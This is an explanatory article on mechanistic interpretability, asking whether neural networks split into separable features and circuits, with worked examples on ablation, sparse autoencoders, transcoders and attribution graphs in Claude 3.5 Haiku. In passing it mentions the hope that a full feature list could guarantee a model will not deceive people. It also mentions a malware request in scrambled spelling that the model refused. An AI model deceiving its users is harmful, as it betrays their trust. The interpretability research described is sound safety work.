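# Neural networks as integrated wholes or as separable features and circuits

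## What it means to divide a network into parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples and slightly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks with billions of weights. Programmers don't write the rules that turn input into output, and people can learn little about how a network works by reading its finished weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that studies the internals of trained networks to try to work out what they compute and how.

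Researchers disagree about the right unit of study. Some divide a network into parts, describe each part, and attribute a share of the network's behaviour to each. Others think the behaviour comes from how the whole network is organised, and that a part may have no role to describe once it is isolated. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since researchers use "part" and "separate" in several senses.

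### The parts that designers build in

The smallest standard unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations on one input are a list of 1,000 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

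Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to the weights. The MLP consists of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately.

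The residual stream, a running vector at each token position, connects the layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. A final matrix turns that sum into a score for each possible next token.

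The same paper contains a small derivation that matters a good deal to anyone who wants to divide a network. Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the result vectors of its heads, $r_1, r_2, \dots$, into one long vector and multiplying by one big output matrix. That looks like mixing. But cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes

$$W^1 r_1 + W^2 r_2 + \dots$$

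so that each head has an output matrix of its own and makes its own contribution to the stream. The numbers are identical either way. Heads in one layer never take each other's outputs as input, and their contributions enter the stream by plain addition.

Although a transformer's components add their outputs to a shared residual stream, their effects on behaviour don't necessarily add. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the stream, and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations for simplicity. They also left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success in understanding them.

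### The parts that training produces

Neurons, heads and layers are there by design. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that such structural parts often fail to match any meaningful role, and that researchers increasingly look for more abstract or distributed ones. The main candidate is the feature: a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, which researchers usually identify with a direction in activation space. (The word "component" covers all of these. It means any part into which someone divides a network, whether a neuron, a head, a layer, a feature or a piece of the weights.)

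Word vectors are the standard example. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites gender and royalty as properties that appear to have their own directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are active with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. This step from features to activations is linear, but the features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

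Williams and colleagues note, though, that "feature" sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. So someone who reports a "feature for positive sentiment" may be claiming that a network represents sentiment, or may be claiming where and in what form it does so. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

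A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, so an observer cannot tell from its activation alone which of them is present.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Each active feature therefore looks like a slight activation of others, an effect researchers call interference.

Polysemanticity and superposition often occur together, but they are different, as the title of the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates. If a layer of two neurons represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions. The directions are at right angles, so measuring along them recovers each feature exactly. Researchers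 look for such directions in real networks with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found one in small transformers that relies on what they named induction heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Finch" and later "Ada" again. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. A head in the second layer uses that information to find the position just after the earlier "Ada", and raises the score of "Finch" as the next token. Models with a single attention layer do not develop this circuit.

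Researchers often study what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. The measured effect depends on which paths of influence are counted. A component's direct effect is its effect on the network's output when every other component's output is held fixed. Its total effect also includes the responses of later components. If an attention head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head that normally adds 1 point adds 3 when the earlier head is ablated, the earlier head has a direct effect of 4 but a total effect of only 2. This kind of compensation is called self-repair.

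### Three senses of "separable"

Calling a component separable could mean that one can *describe* it alone, stating what it responds to or computes without mentioning the rest of the network. It could also mean that one can *credit* it alone with a definite amount of some effect, which stays the same whatever the other components are doing. Or it could mean that one can *change* it alone, editing or deleting it to get an intended result while other behaviour stays as it was. People easily confuse these meanings, because a clear description of a part feels like evidence that one could also credit it or edit it.

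Two parts of a network can be described separately even when their contributions to the output can't be separated. Suppose a toy spam filter multiplies two scores, one for how much an email is about money and one for how unfamiliar the sender is. The part that computes each score can be described in one line without mentioning the other. But there is no good way to say how much of a high spam score is due to the money detector, since removing either part would reduce the score to zero.

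A part can also get exact credit for its effect on the output without anyone being able to describe what it does. For example, a polysemantic neuron might feed straight into a final sum with weight 0.5. It contributes exactly half its activation on every input, regardless of what else happens, but nobody may be able to say what it detects. If it responds to both legal text and recipes, it also fails the test of change, because lowering its weight to alter the output on legal text alters the output on recipes too.

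A network's function does not always determine what each of its parts does. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* considers a network with two intermediate neurons and one output neuron. It argues that when the function is non-decomposable, the intermediate neurons' roles depend on each other, and the function alone leaves each role entirely open. Suppose, for example, that a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One intermediate neuron can detect "at least one is on" and the other "both are on", with the output neuron subtracting the second from the first. Alternatively, one can detect "left without right" and the other "right without left", with the output neuron adding them. Someone who knew only the function could not tell which organisation the network used. The organisation can also affect how the network handles new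 inputs. In the paper's example, organisations that fit the training data perfectly still differ on inputs outside it.

### A worked example with two parts

Credit is the easiest sense of division to test with arithmetic. Suppose a network has two components with outputs $a$ and $b$, and let $y$ be the output of the whole network. Ablating a component means setting its output to zero.

| Case | Rule and values | Output | Loss without $a$ | Loss without $b$ | Loss without both |
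|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $y = 2a + b$, with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Interacting | $y = a \times b$, with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Redundant | $y = \max(a, b)$, with $a = b = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the additive case, the single losses, 4 and 3, sum to the output of 7, and each component's share does not depend on the other. In the interacting case, ablating either component removes all 6, so the single losses sum to 12, twice the output. In the redundant case, either component alone can produce the full output. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would find no loss and might conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the output to zero.

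The general test is to compare the sum of the single losses with the joint loss. If they are equal the components are additive on that input. If the sum is larger they interact, and if it is smaller they are redundant. (A statistician would call redundancy an interaction as well. The separate name is handy because it misleads in the opposite direction, hiding importance where multiplication exaggerates it.)

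If we remove the components one after another and credit each with the drop when it is removed, the shares always add up. But for the product, the component removed first gets the full 6 and the other gets nothing, so the shares mostly reflect the order of removal.

The result also depends on what value replaces an ablated component. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both average 1 over many inputs, and ablation replaces each with its average instead of zero. Ablating $a$ in the product now lowers the output by 3, ablating $b$ lowers it by 4, and ablating both lowers it by 5. The components still interact, but they no longer look equally important. The classification can also change with the input. Under zero ablation, $\max(a, b)$ is redundant when both values are 3, but when $a = 5$ and $b = 0$, the losses from ablating $a$, $b$ and both are 5, 0 and 5, which is additive. A claim that two heads are additive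 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the kind of ablation.

### Systems that nearly come apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon worked out what it would mean for a system to divide approximately into parts. He defined a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. He thought a person could believe that the parts and their laws fix everything about the whole and still be a "pragmatic holist", because working out the whole from the parts is not trivial.

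Simon's first example of a decomposable system is a rarefied gas, whose molecules affect each other so little that a physicist can treat them as independent. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules become significant. In a *nearly decomposable* system, the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible.

Simon's main example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles into a matrix. When the cubicles are sorted by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and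 every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than a small number ε.

In systems with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough.

Simon acknowledged that near-decomposability is a demanding condition. Few conceivable systems meet it, and the smaller ε has to be, the fewer do. He nonetheless believed that such systems are common in nature, and he explained why with the example of two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 parts, and each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. One builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, so he loses little work at each interruption. The other's unfinished watch falls to pieces when he is interrupted, so he takes about 4,000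 times as long to finish one. Simon argued that, for the same reason, the complex systems that have had time to evolve are the layered ones. But training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together instead of assembling the network from stable pieces, so his argument gives no direct reason to expect near-decomposability there.

A transformer fits Simon's picture only partly. Heads within a layer cannot influence one another, and later layers receive only the sum of what earlier ones have added, which is an aggregate. But a room's temperature is one number, while the residual stream at each position has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, enough to carry a lot of detail from any early component to any later one. The residual stream therefore looks more like consumption in Simon's economic example than like a wall between rooms. Most industries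 have strong links to only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, and Simon had to loosen his definition to allow for it.

### Fixed roles, and roles that depend on the whole

Simon's scale concerns how strongly parts interact. A related contrast from philosophy of biology concerns whether a part keeps its role. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson studied two ways of explaining systems in the life sciences, both of which are useful but can fail. Decomposition means trying to distinguish a system's functional and structural components, and localization means assigning particular functions to particular structures.

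Attempts to divide a system into parts fail least in what Bechtel and Richardson called aggregative systems. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, which borrows their scheme, gives clocks and cars as examples. Each part has its own task, and the whole works by combining these tasks. In more complex machines, "one component may affect and be affected by several others". In integrated systems, at the far end of the scheme, the organisation of the whole shapes what the parts do.

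In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2012) places systems on a continuum from aggregate to integrated, with near-decomposable systems in between. He concludes that analysis into components does not apply to integrated systems, where interactions are strong and nonlinear. He cites the biologist Richard Levins, who around 1970 described systems whose subsystems "have evolved together, and are not even obviously separable". The components of a trained network have developed together in much the same way.

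Some writers deny that strong interaction between parts makes a system indivisible. Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, agrees that brain parts change their function with context, and gives up "atomism", the view that explanation must start from what each part does intrinsically. He argues that the system can still be decomposed if researchers can also find the mechanisms that register the context and reorganise the parts. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, holds that Bechtel and Richardson overstate how much feedback and nonlinearity undermine decomposition. For White, decomposition depends on whether a part obeys the same causal laws inside the system as it does in isolation, and in pathways it often may not.

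A neural network trivially passes White's test at the level of single neurons, and more cleanly than any cell does. Once training ends, a neuron's weights are fixed, and it applies the same formula to its inputs in every context. The meaning and effect of its output can still vary, because both depend on the state of everything around it. The spam filter's money detector never changes its formula, but it has no effect on the score when the sender is familiar.

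Researchers who divide a network can still study the whole. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe a further step, recomposition. After breaking a function down and assigning the pieces to parts, researchers build the system back up to see how the parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained this by finding neurons deep in the model that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

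A trained network counts as aggregative, for a given division and a given behaviour, if it meets two conditions. Over a wide range of inputs, the losses from ablating each component alone must add up to the loss from ablating them together. The description of each component must also hold on new inputs without changes.

To show that a network is nearly decomposable, a researcher would need something like Simon's matrix. They would alter each component's output slightly, record how much every later component changes, and look for a grouping that gathers the large entries into blocks. A few numbers should also be enough to summarize one group's influence on another, as a room's temperature summarizes its influence on other rooms. The researcher should choose ε beforehand, since almost any system counts as nearly decomposable if ε is large enough.

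The signs of an integrated network are that every grouping of components leaves strong effects between groups, that the loss from removing a component depends heavily on what else is missing, and that the same component plays different roles as the rest of the network changes state. This class is the hardest to establish, because a failed search for a grouping may only mean that the researcher started from the wrong components. For example, the two polysemantic neurons with features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) look entangled if the researcher takes neurons as the parts, even though the features separate completely when directions are used instead.

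## The case for learned features and circuits

If a network can look entangled only because someone chose the wrong parts, anyone who wants to divide it needs a way to find the right ones. The most developed attempt began with researchers studying one image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) summarized their findings in three claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

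Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They modeled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought a strong claim could be worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Nobody trained it to find curves, yet one of its early layers contains ten neurons that detect curved lines and edges, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

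Several kinds of evidence indicate that these neurons detect curves. When researchers adjust an image to make one of the neurons as active as possible, they get a picture of curves. The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle. It also responds to artificial drawings of curves at that angle, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When researchers gradually rotate a photograph, one neuron's activation falls as the neuron for the next orientation becomes more active.

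*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up by Cammarata and others, examined weak activations more closely, since a second, unrelated function might appear there. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases had no obvious curve. Weighted by activation, however, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The follow-up argues that the rest is mostly labelling error and noise, so any second function would have to be rare. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the neurons' activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" is a good but inexact description.

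The claim about circuits depends on how the network builds these neurons. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, connects each simple detector to each full detector. When the two respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector becomes active when the simple one detects a short piece of curve at each point along that arc. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc and suppress the full detector. For full detectors with other orientations, the pattern of weights rotates to match, so the same description applies to the whole family.

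Someone who understood this algorithm should be able to rebuild it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small artificial network by hand. Its neurons responded much as the originals did to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. This is about the strongest evidence possible that researchers can describe a part of a network separately. It is weaker evidence about the network as a whole, because the original circuit also has many small weights that nobody has explained.

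Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), which is evidence that features recur across networks. They called this evidence anecdotal. It covered a couple of simple visual features, and they had not checked whether the circuits behind those features matched too.

Olah and colleagues also found neurons that were hard to analyze this way. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings. In one case, the network had a dedicated car detector and then spread its output over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" such neurons into pure features.

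### Why a residual stream invites sums

Transformers gave researchers another reason to expect separable parts. Their layers communicate only by adding vectors to the residual stream, so Elhage and colleagues could calculate "virtual weights" that directly connect any two layers. If an earlier layer sends its output through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer takes its input through $W_I^2$, the virtual weights are the product $W_I^2W_O^1$, which gives the strength of the connection however many layers lie between them.

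The same addition lets one rewrite a small transformer as a sum of paths. Take a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. Let $W_E$ turn tokens into vectors, let $H_1, H_2, \dots$ be the operations of the heads, and let $W_U$ turn the final vectors into scores. Then

$$W_U(I + H_1 + H_2 + \dots)W_E = W_UW_E + W_UH_1W_E + W_UH_2W_E + \dots$$

where $I$ leaves its input unchanged. Each term on the right is a complete route from the input to the scores. The term $W_UW_E$ skips the heads, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Once the heads' attention weights are known, every term is linear, and one can study each alone and add up the results.

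MLPs are nonlinear, so they break this expansion. The residual stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. So researchers who wanted additive accounts of large models needed a way to find features in superposition and a way to deal with the MLPs.

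### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for features in superposition by training on a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations. For an activation vector $x$, an encoder calculates a much longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

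ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $f$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which favours descriptions with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

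A small example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Only the feature along (1, 0) is active, with strength 2, so $x = (2, 0)$. Measuring $x$ along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, and ReLU removes them, leaving $f = (2, 0, 0)$. But $f = (3, 1, 1)$ would reconstruct $x$ equally well, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty favors the first description because its entries sum to 2 rather than 5.

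The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly understate the feature even in this ideal case. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the active entry is 1.95 instead of 2. The penalty also pushes towards a sparse description whether or not the network's own variables are sparse.

People then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer, and by Anthropic's summary they extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that the method needs no labelled data and takes orders of magnitude less computing than training the original model. That paper also repeated the hope of "enumerative safety", that a complete list of a model's features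 might let researchers guarantee that the model will not deceive people or do other dangerous things.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A list of features describes the network's state at one point, but not how the network reached that state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) illustrates this with a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An experiment on one sentence may show that the surname feature helped activate the later one, but not whether the same would happen in other sentences, or whether a feature for English surnames would have had the same effect.

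A transcoder is a sparse autoencoder with a different target. It takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, still under a sparsity penalty. Each of its features has an input direction $e$, which determines when it is active, and an output direction $d$, which it adds to the stream. As *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) sets out, the contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is then

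$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ changes with the input $x$, but the product in brackets is the same for every input. Researchers can therefore study a feature's connections without choosing a particular input, although a large connection can have no effect if the two features are never active together.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that takes its input at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting these features in place of all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. (The prompts were ones where the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

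That isn't accurate enough to explain what the original did on a particular prompt, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original, measure the transcoder's reconstruction error at every layer and token, and add the errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features.

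An attribution graph shows those contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens and the errors, and its edges represent how much each node adds to another. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically removing nine nodes in ten and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The error nodes represent the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They influence later nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. An error may contain a computation for which the transcoder has no feature, so it isn't necessarily noise. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling,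 and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing the attention patterns hides more of the computation, and the graph has no error node for what is missing. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to the earlier "Sally", which the 2021 account of induction circuits explained.

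### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their opening example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for the prompt word "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promote the name of some capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". The Texas and "say a capital" features also raise that score directly. The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model uses the two-step route and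 a shortcut at once.

The researchers formed each group in this account by hand from several features. One of the Texas features, for example, is most active on text about Texan law and government, which has little to do with this prompt.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

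They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to get if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

These experiments support separability in the sense of change, at least for groups of features, because when researchers altered one step, the others mostly stayed the same. They are weaker evidence for separability in the sense of credit. The contributions in the graph add up exactly, but that is because the researchers froze everything that would have stopped them from adding. The tests were also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually tried several layers for each intervention and kept the one with the largest effect, and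 that they held attention fixed during the interventions.

Addition gives a finer test, because anyone can work out what each part should do. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway in Haiku that calculates the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit was the same as in 9 + 9. The match may be partly luck, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would give 92 by the same reasoning.

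Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Still, a quarter is a lot for a commercial language model, and enough to show that some of its behaviour can be broken down into steps that people can name. It is still unclear whether the other three-quarters need a better dictionary or a different approach.

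### Is everything in a network a feature?

Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, thought the field was drifting towards a much stronger claim than its evidence supported. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith distinguishes several ideas that people often conflate. The weak linear hypothesis is that networks represent some or many features as directions, while the strong version extends this to all, or nearly all, features. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network.

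Smith accepts the weak hypothesis, which has a good deal of evidence behind it. But finding many linear features doesn't show that the network contains nothing else. Only the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity together imply that a long enough list of features would describe the whole network, and enumerative safety needs such a list.

Smith argues against monosemanticity by pointing out that it's unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog", for example, could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with spare capacity could learn nine features, one for each combination, instead of the six the network uses. In the extreme, it could learn one feature for every example in its data, in which case a longer list of features would give us less understanding of the network.

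Some directions may also have a clear function but no meaning in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out the counter's purpose from a list of the texts where its value is high. According to Smith, a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can differ between circuits.

The argument against the strong linear hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can represent something tacitly. A chess player needs some representation of the board but may not need a stored statement of how knights move. That knowledge may consist entirely of habits that produce legal moves. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, in which case no part of the program needs to contain the reason for the choice. If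 language models do anything similar, circuits are more fundamental than features, which are only the products of some circuits.

Readers raised objections from both sides. One argued that we should expect directions wherever a network combines several properties and makes decisions based on them in the same layer, since a simple decision boundary has a direction at right angles to it. Smith replied that the best reason to believe in linear features is that people keep finding robust ones. Another reader doubted that current methods could distinguish a network with non-linear representations from one whose features are linear but incomprehensible to people. Smith agreed that these are separate possibilities and that the linear hypothesis is hard to test on its own. But Smith added that a strong version of the hypothesis seems to predict one true set of features on which good autoencoders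 should converge, and knew of no evidence for that even in toy models.

The 2025 work on circuits answers part of this critique. Attribution graphs show what a feature does on a given prompt as well as when it is active, and the addition study found intermediate variables of roughly the kind Smith described. One feature responds to a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. But when Ameisen and colleagues relied only on example texts, they sometimes mistook such a feature for one that represents the answer's last digit. They corrected the label only because they could check every two-digit sum. This supports Smith's complaint about reading a feature's meaning off its examples, but it also suggests that better methods can sometimes overcome the problem.

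The researchers also had trouble determining what counts as one concept. They collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no single "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders gave narrower features. This is why they grouped features by hand in the Dallas graph.

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to know whether a model represents a particular thing. Smith says that searching for explicit features may be perfectly useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but cannot guarantee that none are left. *Position* (2025) recommends in its subtitle that researchers use sparse autoencoders "to discover unknowns", which requires only the weak hypothesis.

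### Feature and circuit work in 2026

Researchers still use these tools widely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, builds feature circuits from transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. The main doubt is whether a transcoder that gives the right output computes it the same way the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a July review, repeats Olah's warning that it may not.

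Ameisen and colleagues had already found a case where the replacement model probably works differently from the original. On a prompt about capitals and countries, transcoders trained one layer at a time showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain of Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. That made the graph easier to read, but if the original model contains the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works. In more general tests on the 18-layer model, the team changed activations in the original and in its replacement and compared the results. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

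*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey from November by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the faults of sparse autoencoders as a standard topic. Some features never become active and others are duplicates. Broad features split into narrow ones, or fail to activate in some cases that a narrower feature covers. The learned features can also change with the random numbers used to start training. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the dangerous failures that tests of behaviour miss. They list the pursuit of complete understanding as one of six orientations in the field. Another is pragmatic, judging methods by their performance on particular safety tasks, where learned features have had mixed results.

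Some researchers have also gone back to neurons, the units built into a network's design. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If so, transcoders use a great deal of computation to learn some features that the network's own neurons already represent.

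## The case for the network's own neurons

If transcoders sometimes relearn neurons that a network already has, researchers may be able to skip the second network and study the neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. Few researchers would have tried studying neurons directly in 2023, when a team at Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

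The broadest claim came in October from Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve-detector studies and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks, and that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence against this view. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

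### The car-and-dog circuit, read again

Much of the evidence against neurons as the units of analysis came from InceptionV1, where a car detector passes its output to a group of neurons that appear to detect dogs. In 2020 Cammarata and his colleagues explained this as superposition. They thought the network represented "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that pattern. He says this is the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

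*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents in the new analysis to trace signals through the circuit and ablate connections. The team found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, including dogs and the fronts of cars. The signal then divides between later circuits that recognise cars and others that recognise dogs.

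The mistaken label came from the old method of adjusting an image until the neuron was as active as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, and the adjustment tended to get stuck on pictures of dogs.

Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, arguing that it responds to a V-shaped outline they share. On this account, a fox's face, a flame or the spray from a fireboat also activates it, while round things suppress it. But it's easy to find some shape that a mixed set of pictures has in common. The evidence for curve detectors was stronger because they responded to drawings of bare curves. The equivalent test here is to show the neuron a drawn V that doesn't resemble a cat or a car.

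Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

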